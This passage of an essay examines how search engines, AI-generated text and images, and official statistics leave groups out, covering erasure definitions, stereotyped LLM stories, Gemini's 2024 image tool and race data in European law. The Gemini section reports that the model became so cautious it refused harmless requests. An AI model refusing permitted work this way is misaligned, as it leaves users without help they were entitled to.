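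The first comparison is less damning than it looks, because new articles are probably more likely to be nominated and a larger share of them are about women. Suppose editors nominate 1 per cent of old biographies and 10 per cent of new ones, regardless of the subject's gender. If there are ten old biographies for every new one, and women are the subjects of 17 per cent of the old and 28 per cent of the new, women will make up 18 per cent of all biographies but 22.5 per cent of nominations. A fair test would compare articles of the same age with equally good sources. Tripodi's second finding comes closer to such a test. Strickland's case shows that the criteria can exclude someone whose work deserved an article.

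### What AI-written answers cite

Search engines increasingly answer a question with an AI-written paragraph followed by a few links. This makes competition for exposure tougher. The tenth result in a list gets some attention, but a reader who stops at the answer gives none to pages it neither uses nor cites.

Many readers stop at the AI summary. Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with an AI summary and 15 per cent of those without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of searches that had one. The summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often, and the three sites together supplied 15 per cent of the sources. A woman without a Wikipedia article is therefore missing from one of the sites that the summaries cite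 most.

Kai-Cheng Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. Only 9 per cent were to news sources, and a small number of outlets received most of those. However, Elisabeth Kirsten and colleagues compared AI search with ordinary Google results in 2025 and found that most of the AI systems drew on a wider range of websites.

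The two findings are compatible, since a system can consult many sites and still favour a few newspapers. Neither shows whether AI answers are better or worse than ranked lists for small publishers or minority communities, and the systems have changed considerably since 2025. Exposure is also harder to estimate in AI answers than in ranked lists, because an answer can rely on a page for its main point or mention it in passing, and the link looks the same in both cases.

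### Under-represented compared with what

Every claim that search results under-represent a group depends on a benchmark. Women are about half the population and were 27 per cent of American chief executives in the figures used for the 2015 study. An image search for chief executives that returned 27 per cent women would match the occupation but not the population. Kay and colleagues wrote that designers could leave the stereotype alone, match reality or show equal numbers, but declined to recommend one.

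Matching search results to an occupation's actual workforce makes sense when people treat the results as information about the world. If half the pictures of chief executives showed women, a student might conclude that women no longer have any trouble getting the job. But a search engine that matches the workforce also repeats whatever discrimination produced it. Its designers must choose which workforce to match, too, because American statistics are a poor guide to who works as a nurse in Bangalore. Researchers have applied the same benchmark to AI-generated text. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025), for example, compares invented workers with American employment data.

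Population share is the better benchmark when the search has nothing to do with a job. No employment statistics could justify results for "person" that are 90 per cent men. Population share is harder to defend as a benchmark for Wikipedia, because past societies kept most women out of the offices and professions that led to published coverage. If half of an encyclopedia's biographies of eighteenth-century generals were about women, it would misrepresent the period. The one-in-five figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from history and how much from editors.

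*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, points out that using relevance to distribute work or customers builds in a judgment about what people "deserve". Relevance seems a natural benchmark, since an employer wants someone who can do the job, but the judgment is only as good as the measure of relevance, which systems often learn from users' choices. Kay and colleagues found that people preferred pictures that matched a job's stereotype and rated such results more highly. A search engine that learned from those choices would treat stereotypical pictures as more relevant.

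Proportional exposure still limits the damage from employers' prejudice. Suppose the women in Singh and Joachims' example are as capable as the men, and score three points lower only because 3 per cent of employers reject women on sight. Sorting by relevance gives the women 45 per cent less exposure than the men. Under the proportional rule they get about 4 per cent less, so the ranking still reflects the prejudice but doesn't magnify it.

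A group's share of the books in a catalogue matters less as a search becomes more specific. *Picking Season* is relevant to a reader who asks for memoirs by undocumented farm workers, however few farm workers write memoirs. If she asks only for "memoirs", thousands of books are relevant, and whether she ever hears of *Picking Season* depends on the order in which they appear.

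## Groups left out of generated text and images

Omissions from generated text and images are harder to notice than omissions from search results. If a search engine never shows *Picking Season*, a persistent reader can still find the book on the library's shelves. But when someone asks a chatbot for a story about a fruit farm, the model makes up the workers, and there is no list of the other workers it might have made up. Researchers who call such an omission a harm have to say what the output should have included.

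### From symbolic annihilation to erasure

The idea that leaving a group out is a harm in itself comes from research on the mass media. George Gerbner and Larry Gross introduced the term "symbolic annihilation" in a 1976 article about television. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) recounts their view that appearing in the media signifies social existence, so a group's absence amounts to its erasure. In 1978 Gaye Tuchman applied the term to women and argued that media bias works through omission, trivialisation and condemnation. Her version therefore covers bad portrayal as well as absence.

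Machine-learning researchers took up the idea under the name "erasure". Sunipa Dev and colleagues made it one of five categories of harm in 2022 and defined it as "the lack of adequate representation of members of a particular social group", whether or not anyone intends it. In a 2023 study of image tagging, Jared Katzman and colleagues gave the example of a system that applies the tags "people", "walking" and "street" to a picture of suffragists marching. The tags are accurate but omit that these were women protesting their treatment under the law.

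*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines erasure differently, as a more extreme form of stereotyping, and includes extreme over-representation. With definitions this loose, two teams can disagree about whether the same output erases anyone without knowing why they disagree.

### What a claim of erasure has to specify

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition of erasure for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They reviewed nine papers on erasure and found that few described what a better output would have looked like. They define erasure as giving something less emphasis than a better alternative would, where "better" means doing less to repeat an unjust pattern.

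Anyone who alleges erasure has to specify six things. Liu and colleagues illustrate them with a program that summarises a news report and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting".

| What the critic must specify | In this case |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what the output erases | The officers' role in the death |
| Object: where the erasure occurs | The summary |
| Base knowledge: what the object should reflect | The news report |
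| Background conditions: the pattern it should not repeat | A media habit of playing down police violence |
| Alternative: a better version | "Police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis: how the two versions differ | The summary obscures who fired |

Whether the summary erases anything depends on the base knowledge, meaning the information the program was given. If the news report never said who fired, the program didn't omit that fact, and any complaint should be directed at the newspaper. If the report did say who fired, this one summary is enough to show erasure, without any statistics. Erasure can also harm people other than its target. The summary plays down what the officers did, but it harms the dead man's family and people who risk the same treatment.

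In another case, someone asked Claude and ChatGPT to list three female deep learning researchers, and both included Yoshua Bengio, a man, in place of a woman.

The definition can't settle every dispute. A police spokesman might accept the rest of the table but deny that the media play down police violence. He and the critic would at least know they disagree about the background conditions rather than about grammar.

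### Every text leaves out almost everything

Most requests specify much less about what belongs in the answer. A hundred-word story about two friends has room for only two people, so it wrongs nobody by leaving out nearly every group. The pattern across many stories is more informative. If a group makes up 6 per cent of the population and a program picks characters at random in proportion, a story with two characters will include nobody from the group 88 per cent of the time. A hundred characters would include nobody from the group only about once in 500 attempts.

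Researchers disagree about which benchmark to use when judging whether groups are represented in proportion. One team measured "geographical erasure" by how readily a model completed phrases such as "I am from" with each country's name, and compared the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. If India had a tenth of the world's English speakers, the model should complete the phrase with "India" a tenth of the time. Liu and colleagues ask why the answers should match English speakers and not, for instance, the model's users. They also find it unclear whether a shortfall erases the country or the English speakers who live there. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes AI models, argues that the field still lacks a systematic way to measure which cultures are most prone to erasure.

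Omissions are easiest to detect when the user supplies a text, because the output can be compared with it. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined how language models rewrite passages in varieties of English from around the world. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.26 per cent of the cultural markers, usually while keeping the meaning. Honorifics, polite formulas and other markers of relationships disappeared 1.9 times as often as distinctive vocabulary. Instructions to preserve the markers reduced the losses by 29 per cent. A count of lost markers doesn't show whether the writer minded, however. A clerk in Delhi whose "Respected Sir" becomes "Hi" may feel that the model has corrected her manners, or she may have wanted to sound more American.

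### Who appears in half a million stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, used the American population as their benchmark. Between August and November 2023 they collected 500,000 very short stories from five models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. They used a hundred prompts to request stories about Americans at school, at work and in their personal lives, without specifying anyone's race, gender or sexuality.

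They estimated race from first names, mainly using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had stated their own race. Each name counts fractionally, so a Maria counts as 72 per cent Latina. They then calculated

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

In stories where neither character had power over the other, 71 to 84 per cent of characters were white, depending on the model and the subject. White characters had a median ratio of about 1.25 to 1.34. For racial minorities, the median ranged from 0.22 (Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work) to 0.66 (Pacific Islanders in the same stories). Non-binary characters had a ratio of about 0.10. These figures describe names more than people, since a reader can imagine a character named Sarah as Black.

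Minority names became much more common when the prompt called for someone who needed help. The table shows how often six names appeared in the stories about school.

| Name | No difference in power | Star student | Struggling student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 28,563 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 14,159 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 14,494 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 2,233 |
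| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 260 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | 134 |

In the generated stories, Maria appears slightly more often than John, so counting appearances would not reveal a problem. But she is the struggling student 94 per cent of the time. In one story John tutors her in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language. Ahmed comes from Cairo and has trouble with English. Shieh and colleagues identify this as the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype.

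The wording of the prompts may have contributed to this pattern. One asked for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", and others also attached the word "American" only to the character with more power. This could have led a model to make the other character foreign. But it can hardly explain the results for the name Jamal, which is common among Black Americans. In the stories about work, characters named Jamal appeared 154 times in the weaker position and once in the stronger one.

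The largest ratios also call for caution. Claude 2.0 was reportedly 1,309 times as likely to give a Latino character the role of struggling student as that of star student, but the five models together produced only 12 star students called Juan. With so few star students in the denominator, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

These models are also old. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 open-ended stories from 23 leading models in ten languages and still found harmful stereotypes, which varied with the language of the prompt and tended to affect groups prominent in the local culture. Their findings are stronger evidence of how newer models portray groups than of which groups they leave out. The consequences may be growing more serious, since Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) mention in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated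 Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* that language models now generate simulated interviews with asylum seekers.

One likely reason for the pattern is that models treat dominant identities as the default. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that models did this in Swedish and English stories. Models might then give a character a minority name mainly when the plot needs somebody different.

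### Cities that never come up

Population figures help less with questions of taste, such as where to go on holiday. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) instead compared parts of the world with one another. They distinguish omission, where a culture doesn't appear, from simplification, where it appears in only one dimension.

To measure omission, researchers gave Google's PaLM 2 model an interest, such as art, museums or history, and asked which city to visit. Eight of the 22 regions they tracked, including West, East and Central Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean, never came up in 280 answers. Southern Europe came up in 49 per cent of answers. London was the only Northern European city in the answers.

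Any answer to "Which city should I visit?" leaves out thousands of cities, and Paris is a reasonable recommendation for someone who loves museums. Qadri and colleagues don't report what a good travel agent would have recommended, so we can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from the model. But some of their prompts asked for architecture, history or "authentic places", and it is hard to believe that Samarkand or Dakar would never suit someone with those interests.

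They also found simplification, with South Asian cities coming up often only when the user wanted a spiritual journey. In a separate test, the older PaLM model wrote 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters in India marked the themes in each. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least were in Africa or Asia. Culture came up in 21 per cent of the descriptions of African cities. One of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture, so the model could have reached roughly that figure by mentioning culture only when asked.

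### Religion in everyday advice

No statistic shows how often a chatbot should mention prayer when a man asks how to save his marriage, so Wingate and colleagues used people's expectations as their benchmark. The researchers, most of whom work at religious universities in the United States, collected 343 questions about topics such as forgiveness, addiction and grief, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT. They then asked 1,125 Americans to rate ten questions each, from 1 to 5, on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion.

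The researchers asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 of the questions. One of the 27, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, graded all the answers, including its own, and was meant to give full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, equivalent to full marks on about one answer in twelve.

This result exaggerates the problem. Wingate and colleagues chose those 150 questions because they showed the largest mismatch between people's expectations and the models' answers, so a large gap was guaranteed. The typical human rating was about 3, which meant "maybe". The paper also contradicts itself on grief, which it lists both among the topics where models mention religion most and among those where they mention it least. One of its examples of an answer without religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

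Across all 343 questions, models were only slightly more likely to mention religion in answers where people expected it more (a correlation of 0.26). They seem to be poor at judging when religion is relevant.

Still, an answer can omit what people expected without wronging anyone. People also expected religion in answers to "How old is the universe?", to which GPT-5.4 replied that it was about 13.8 billion years old. That reply gives the age, and anyone who wanted to discuss Genesis can ask. Omitting something matters more when the person needed it and would not have known to ask for it. For example, a man weighed down by guilt who gets a seven-point plan for self-improvement may not realise that confession was an option, although a practising Catholic surely would.

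It also matters whether the omission repeats an existing injustice, and "religion" is too broad a category to judge that. It is hard to argue that silence about religion lowers the standing of American Christians, a large and influential group. The argument might be stronger for Sikhs. But a model that mentioned a pastor in every answer and never mentioned a Sikh teacher would get a perfect score, so this benchmark can't detect the erasure of a minority faith.

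### From accuracy to equal standing

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that much of this research applies the wrong standard. Researchers often try to make a model's depictions of a group more accurate by collecting its members' views, training the model to reproduce them and testing how closely it does so. Engelmann and Susser accept that inaccuracy can be a warning sign, but give three reasons why accuracy shouldn't be the goal.

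An accurate depiction of a group can help keep its status low. When Safiya Noble studied image searches in 2013, the results mostly showed doctors as men and nurses as women. This was roughly true of the American workforce but arguably reinforced women's lower status. Someone also has to decide which depiction of a group is accurate. Companies can consult the group, but they usually choose whom to consult and whether to act on the advice. Groups also have no fixed boundaries or agreed views, so training on an average of members' judgments may produce a depiction that many of them reject.

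Engelmann and Susser would instead apply Nancy Fraser's test of justice and ask whether a model's outputs help or hinder people in taking part in society as peers. On this view, an inaccurate depiction is unjust only if it contributes to someone's lower standing, and an accurate one can be unjust too.

Engelmann and Susser also distinguish leaving a group out from portraying it with the symbols of a dominant group, and they use the word "erasure" only for the second. For example, an image generator asked for a Yoruba wedding might show a Yoruba couple in Western wedding clothes, a white gown and a dinner jacket. They think that a group repeatedly shown like this gradually loses the power to define itself.

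The wedding picture also illustrates their doubts about accuracy. Many Yoruba couples hold a white wedding as well as a traditional one, so the picture isn't false. A rule that Yoruba brides must always wear traditional cloth would caricature them. Under Fraser's theory, it is wrong to fail to acknowledge what is distinctive about people, as the wedding picture may do, and also wrong to burden them with too much difference, as the stories about Maria and Ahmed do.

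### Whether proportional representation would be enough

Giving every group a share of the characters equal to its share of the population may not be enough to meet this standard. It would correct the ratio of 0.22 for Middle Eastern characters, but it wouldn't change the roles they play. It also wouldn't change the roles given to Maria, who already appears as often as John.

Giving a group its share of generated images wouldn't prevent simplified portrayals. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's use of generative AI, a participant called Ann recalls asking ChatGPT for a Christmas picture of Black women and getting "the same type of black women". Black women presumably had as large a share of the picture as she could have asked for, but it showed no variety among them.

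Proportional representation may also be too little for a very small group. If a group makes up half a per cent of the population, a child who belongs to it would meet one character like herself in every hundred two-person stories. But nobody is wronged if a story about two brothers in a Polish village contains only Poles. Proportional representation is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for just recognition. A large departure from it, like those Shieh and colleagues measured, still needs explaining.

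Engelmann and Susser's standard is hard to apply because there is little evidence of the kind it requires. They say a group has grounds for a remedy if someone can reasonably show that an output impedes the group's equal participation. Experiments on image searches found mostly small effects on people's beliefs, and the only hiring decisions they changed were hypothetical. Shieh and colleagues did not test readers. They relied on earlier psychological research, including work on "stereotype threat", the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. Psychologists dispute how large that effect is.

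The standard also leaves designers without an answer for now. Engelmann and Susser stress that no formula can calculate equal participation and that the public has to argue it out. They say only that there are reasonable arguments on both sides even about whether image searches should show a higher proportion of female doctors than exists in reality, and that people would need to decide collectively. But a company that releases an image generator has to give it some default in the meantime, and if the company doesn't choose one, it accepts whatever the training data produce.

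### Gemini's diverse soldiers

The standard example used to warn against forced diversity is a feature for generating pictures of people that Google launched in its Gemini app in February 2024. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of ethnicities by default. According to MobileSyrup, a technology site, it produced racially diverse people when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers.

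Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke". Their complaint was partly about omission. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Google stopped Gemini's image tool from generating people about three weeks after the tool's launch.

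Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the tuning had failed to allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

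The picture of a racially mixed Nazi unit strongly supports the worry that forced diversity misrepresents the world. We can even call it erasure under Liu and colleagues' definition, with the history of Nazi Germany as the base knowledge, because it plays down the regime's racism much as "officer-involved shooting" plays down what the police did. It also shows members of groups the regime persecuted as its willing servants, so it seems unlikely to improve anyone's standing.

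This objection is much weaker for requests that don't refer to particular people or events. Raghavan gave the example of someone walking a dog. There is no fact about who that person is, so showing a variety of dog walkers misrepresents nobody. A request for "a chief executive" is harder because it raises the same choice of benchmark as an image search for the job. It is also often unclear from the request whether the user wants to learn about chief executives or just needs a picture for a slide.

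## Official statistics as evidence of discrimination

When schools, hospitals or the police treat a group unfairly, the unfairness often shows up only as a pattern across thousands of decisions. Someone who objects to it then has no single example to point to, as she would if she were objecting to a picture of a racially mixed Nazi unit. Official statistics may be the only record of the pattern, and many countries don't collect them.

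In 1999, campaigners in the Czech city of Ostrava believed that officials were sending Roma children to special schools for pupils with learning disabilities, regardless of their ability. There were no official figures on pupils' ethnicity, so the campaigners asked the city's head teachers how many of their pupils were Roma.

| | Roma pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| In special schools | 762 | 598 |
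| In ordinary primary schools | 753 | 32,619 |
| Share in special schools | 50.3% | 1.8% |

A Roma child was about 28 times as likely as another child to be in a special school. Eighteen Roma pupils took their case, *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2007.

### What a statistical complaint needs

Their complaint depended on four things:

- A recognised category. Somebody had to decide which pupils were Roma. Here the head teachers did, and the government objected that the figures reflected only their opinions.
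- Enough people in it. With 1,515 Roma pupils, chance could not explain the difference.
- A comparison. The 762 Roma pupils in special schools prove little until we know how many Roma pupils were in ordinary schools, and the same two numbers for everyone else.
- A body obliged to respond. The court held that reliable and significant statistics shifted the burden to the government, which then had to show that the difference had nothing to do with ethnicity. The government had no figures of its own to offer.

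Sound statistics achieve little when no one is required to respond to them. In 1987 Warren McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, relied on a study in which defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The US Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld his sentence, by five votes to four, because the study did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case.

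### The data paradox in HIV policy

Some governments deny that a group exists, so their statistics have no category for it and don't count its members. *The Uncounted* (Davis, 2020) describes how this happens in HIV policy. Health agencies use the term "key populations" for the people most vulnerable to HIV: sex workers, people who inject drugs, transgender people, and men who have sex with men. Many countries criminalise them, so they hide. Officials then deny or play down their existence, nobody studies their health, and the lack of studies seems to prove the officials right. Davis calls this the data paradox, a phrase she takes from Stefan Baral and Matthew Greenall.

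The paradox affects who gets money. Davis describes how donors with shrinking budgets used maps of "hot spots" and cost-effectiveness software to find where they could prevent the most infections. A group that nobody has counted can't show up on such a map. According to Aidspan, the Global Fund, a major funder of HIV programmes, said it wanted applications based on sound epidemiological analysis, although groups representing key populations knew most countries had large gaps in their data.

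Davis, Goedel and colleagues (2017), in *Punitive laws, key population size estimates, and Global AIDS Response Progress Reports*, tested part of this account on 154 countries. They looked for countries that had no estimate of how many men have sex with men, or an estimate below 1 per cent of the male population, which they considered implausible. This was true of half the countries where gay sex was legal, 87.1 per cent of those that punished it with prison or fines, and all of those that punished it with death.

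The association is strong, but the study didn't control for other differences between countries. Countries that criminalise gay sex may also be poorer or have weaker statistical offices. If half the countries without such laws also lack a plausible estimate, criminalisation can't be the only cause.

Bad counts can also make a failing programme look successful. Twelve countries reported that at least 90 per cent of men who have sex with men had taken an HIV test. Algeria's figure came from a survey of 59 men, 57 of whom had collected their results. Indonesia reported 92 per cent, but this was apparently the share of tested men who had collected their results, and only 39 per cent had taken a test. Hungary reported 100 per cent after surveying 388 men. Davis and colleagues blame low or missing population estimates, though the Algerian and Indonesian errors look more like careless use of surveys.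 According to Leonard's *Exposing the Costs of Uncounting*, Alex Cobham, whose book *The Uncounted* has the same title as Davis's, argues that poor data can be more insidious than missing data because they give false confidence.

The evidence that missing data contribute to denial is more anecdotal. The paper *Key populations and human rights in the context of HIV services rendition* reports that some people involved in HIV policy in Ghana cited the lack of data to argue that human rights problems did not systematically keep anyone from services. Baral said in Global Health NOW's *The Global AIDS Fight Has a Data Problem* (2024) that the available data were pushing leading programmes in South Africa to merge HIV care with general health services, which key populations tend to avoid.

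Funders can break the loop by insisting on a count, and Davis found that their pressure was having some effect in a few countries. But when Kenya's government planned a study that would have gathered biometric data from key populations, those groups resisted because they feared the data could lead to arrests.

### Missing data as a political demand

The Kenyan dispute fits a definition of missing data that Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio propose in a chapter of *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024). They count data as missing when nobody records them despite social and political demands that someone should. No census records people's shoe size, but those data aren't missing in this sense because nobody is demanding them. It also matters who is demanding the data, and from whom. In Kenya the ministry wanted data that the groups were keeping from it, whereas in most of the chapter's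 examples citizens want data that a state won't produce.

In 1980, relatives of people seized by Argentina's military dictatorship petitioned it to publish the names and whereabouts of the missing. The petition had more than 12,000 signatures. After the return to democracy, the state compiled a list of 8,961 names, starting from about 7,000 that CLAMOR, a group based in Brazil, had already collected. Human rights organisations still dispute the total and put it at 30,000, but the state's list was enough for it to begin legal proceedings.

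In Brazil, journalists and a research organisation use an access-to-information law to obtain each state's figures on killings by police. In 2021, 11 of the 26 states did not provide data on the victims' race. In the others, 81.5 per cent of the victims were Black. Such figures usually count Black and mixed-race people together, and about 56 per cent of Brazilians describe themselves as one or the other. The disparity could be larger or smaller in the states that did not provide data.

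Sometimes people do the counting themselves. Feminicide is the killing of a woman because of her gender. Many Latin American countries have made it a separate crime, so the official figures depend on whether a prosecutor applies the label. In Mexico, prosecutors applied it to about a quarter of the killings of women in 2022. María Salguero began mapping these killings in 2016, largely from news reports, so a death appears on her map whatever the prosecutor calls it. The Data + Feminism Lab at MIT has found more than 180 organisations worldwide that record lethal gender-related violence.

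Records built from the news have their own gaps, because reporters don't cover every death and may take less interest in the killing of a poor or transgender woman. These records provide a minimum count, which can show that an official count is too low. They are less reliable for comparing regions, since a region with more newspapers may seem more violent. Catherine D'Ignazio, who studied the people who keep these records, found none who thought data alone would bring change.

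### Whether states should record race

Jungs de Almeida and colleagues want states to publish data on race, but many European states don't collect any. France and Germany don't ask about race or ethnicity in official surveys, though some countries, such as Romania and Hungary, ask about ethnicity in the census.

European Union officials increasingly favour collecting data by asking people about their racial or ethnic origin. Michaela Moua, the EU's first anti-racism coordinator, has said that such data make the scale of discrimination visible and allow governments to design policies against it. In a 2004 EU survey, 93 per cent of experts agreed that data are vital for acting against discrimination, although people who work on discrimination are likely to hold that view.

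French opponents of ethnic statistics appeal to the kind of universalism Charles Taylor described, in which the state treats everyone alike as citizens. They fear official categories would harden the divisions being measured. In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race, but could use facts such as a person's name, birthplace or earlier nationality. French researchers therefore compare people by where their parents were born, which reveals a good deal about the children of immigrants but much less about their grandchildren.

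The philosopher Magali Bessone argues that removing the word "race" from French law takes away victims' legal means of fighting racial discrimination. The National Assembly voted unanimously in 2018 to remove the word from the constitution, but parliament never completed the amendment, and the criminal code still forbids discrimination based on "supposed race". A state can therefore ban racial discrimination without counting people by race, though it will then struggle to measure how common the offence is.

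James, Thompson and Hendl, in *Who Counts in Official Statistics?* (2025), make the most detailed case against this approach, using Germany as their example. Their argument, published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Without statistics on racialised groups, meaning groups that others treat as races, a government is poorly equipped to address or even acknowledge discrimination against them.
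2. Germany uses "migration background" as a substitute for race in its statistics.
3. This substitute puts many people in the wrong group.
4. German statistics therefore hide much racial discrimination.
5. The resulting ignorance is both a product of racial injustice and one of the things that sustain it.

They conclude that Germany should change how it collects data on discrimination, under the leadership of experts from the groups affected.

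Premise 3 is the best supported, because it follows from the definition of "migration background". Someone has a migration background if they, or at least one of their parents, did not acquire German citizenship by birth. This includes a white German with a Swedish mother but not a Black German whose parents were both German by birth. Germany's statistical office has since introduced a narrower category, "immigration history", for people who immigrated themselves or whose parents both did. This category would still leave out the Black German, and would leave out the white German too.

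To support premise 4, James and colleagues cite a study of deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Foreign nationals in Germany died more often than Germans, and death rates were higher in neighbourhoods and occupations with many people who had a migration background. The researchers could not tell how much of these differences was due to racism. Better categories would have shown whether Black Germans died more often, but would not have been enough to explain why, because income, housing and type of work also affect the risk.

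Premise 5 is the hardest to establish. It draws on the philosopher Charles Mills's idea of "white ignorance", which covers false beliefs, and the absence of true ones, that result from white domination. James and colleagues adopt Annette Martín's version, in which the ignorance must arise systematically from processes that produce racial injustice and must actively help to perpetuate it. They argue that a colour-blind ideal leads officials to avoid racial categories, and that the resulting lack of figures protects existing inequalities from challenge.

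That is plausible, but they don't identify a German policy that would have changed if officials had had the data. Britain and the United States record race in detail and still had large racial gaps in COVID deaths. But the argument doesn't depend on such a strong premise. If the government says it wants to measure racial discrimination and the present category can't do that, the government has a reason to change the category.

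James and colleagues acknowledge reasons for caution. Germany collects these data in a compulsory household survey, so people may have no real chance to refuse. Many Germans also associate racial records with the Nazis' use of registers, and the German word *Rasse* suggests a biological division of humanity. James and colleagues think other methods of collection could reduce these risks, and point to the Afrozensus, a survey that Black Germans organised and in which participants described their own identity. 93 per cent of participants said that others did not believe them when they spoke about discrimination, and 65 per cent reported discrimination in health care. The survey documents what its participants experienced, but it has no comparison group, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part.

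### Gypsies, Roma and Travellers in British data

Britain records ethnicity, but its treatment of three small groups shows that having a category isn't enough. Romani Gypsies have lived in Britain for about 500 years, Irish Travellers are a separate people of Irish origin, and most of the people British officials call Roma came more recently from central and eastern Europe. An English court recognised Gypsies as an ethnic group in 1988, but the census for England and Wales added a "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" box only in 2011. It added a "Roma" box in 2021, when about 71,000 people ticked the first box and about 100,000 the second.

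Lancaster University's *Count us properly*, a blog post calling for reform, points out that public bodies group Gypsies, Roma and Irish Travellers differently. The Office for National Statistics combines Gypsies with Irish Travellers, while the Department for Education combines them with Roma, so neither gives Romani Gypsies their own category. An analyst could in principle work out the number of Gypsy children by subtracting the Department's count of Irish Travellers from the census's "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" total for the same children. But this would work only if every family gave the same answer in both sets of data, and families who distrust officials may not.

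A merged category can hide inequality completely. Suppose schools suspend 5 per cent of all pupils in a year, but 9 per cent of Romani Gypsies and 1 per cent of Roma. If the two groups are the same size, the rate for "Gypsy/Roma" is 5 per cent, the same as the rate for all pupils. Merging a small group into a large one also hides inequality. Suppose Travellers are 1 per cent of a hospital's white patients, and the hospital readmits 15 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the other white patients. The rate for all white patients is then 5.1 per cent.

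Health records are the worst case in the Lancaster post. The post cites NHS figures for 2023–24 on 267,585 people whom hospitals and care homes in England had detained because of cognitive impairment, mental illness or a neurological disorder. The figures list 87 per cent as white, 4 per cent as Asian, Black or mixed, and 9 per cent as unknown, and don't mention Gypsies, Roma or Travellers. If these groups were detained in proportion to their census numbers, roughly 800 of them would have been detained. The ethnicity of about 24,000 people is unknown, so the true number could be several times higher without anyone noticing.

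English school statistics have identified Gypsy/Roma and Irish Traveller pupils, though imperfectly, for about two decades. They usually show these pupils with the lowest average exam results of any ethnic group and the highest exclusion rates. The inequality has persisted even though it has been recorded throughout that time. The post goes too far in calling these children "effectively invisible" in national safeguarding data, since it also says they are over-represented in the child welfare system, which requires someone to have counted them.

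Separate categories for each group would help, but they would produce smaller numbers, with wide margins of error and a risk of exposing individuals. The Lancaster post asks statisticians to protect anonymity without routinely suppressing small groups. It also asks governments to build trust, because many people will not tick the box for their group until they feel safe.

### What European and American law allows

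The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes it harder for companies to check their software for discrimination, because it forbids them to process data about race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

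The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that exception in July 2026 through a new Article 4a. The exception now covers other AI systems and models, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Processing must still be strictly necessary. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* sets out, a provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. The provider must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete them in good time.

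In January, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reported. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, says the final text "weakens or complicates" the safeguards for sensitive data.

Article 4a permits companies to look for bias but does not require them to. A separate part of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even with permission, a French bank that wants to test its lending software for racial bias still has no record of its customers' race, and customers can refuse to provide it.

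On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a separate "data omnibus", which is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it would weaken data protection and open more personal data to AI training.

In the United States, recent federal decisions have both added and removed categories. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for federal statistics, added "Middle Eastern or North African", a group previously counted as white. It also merged the questions about Hispanic origin and race, and gave agencies five years to comply. In December 2025, under a new administration, the government's chief statistician said officials were reviewing the changes.

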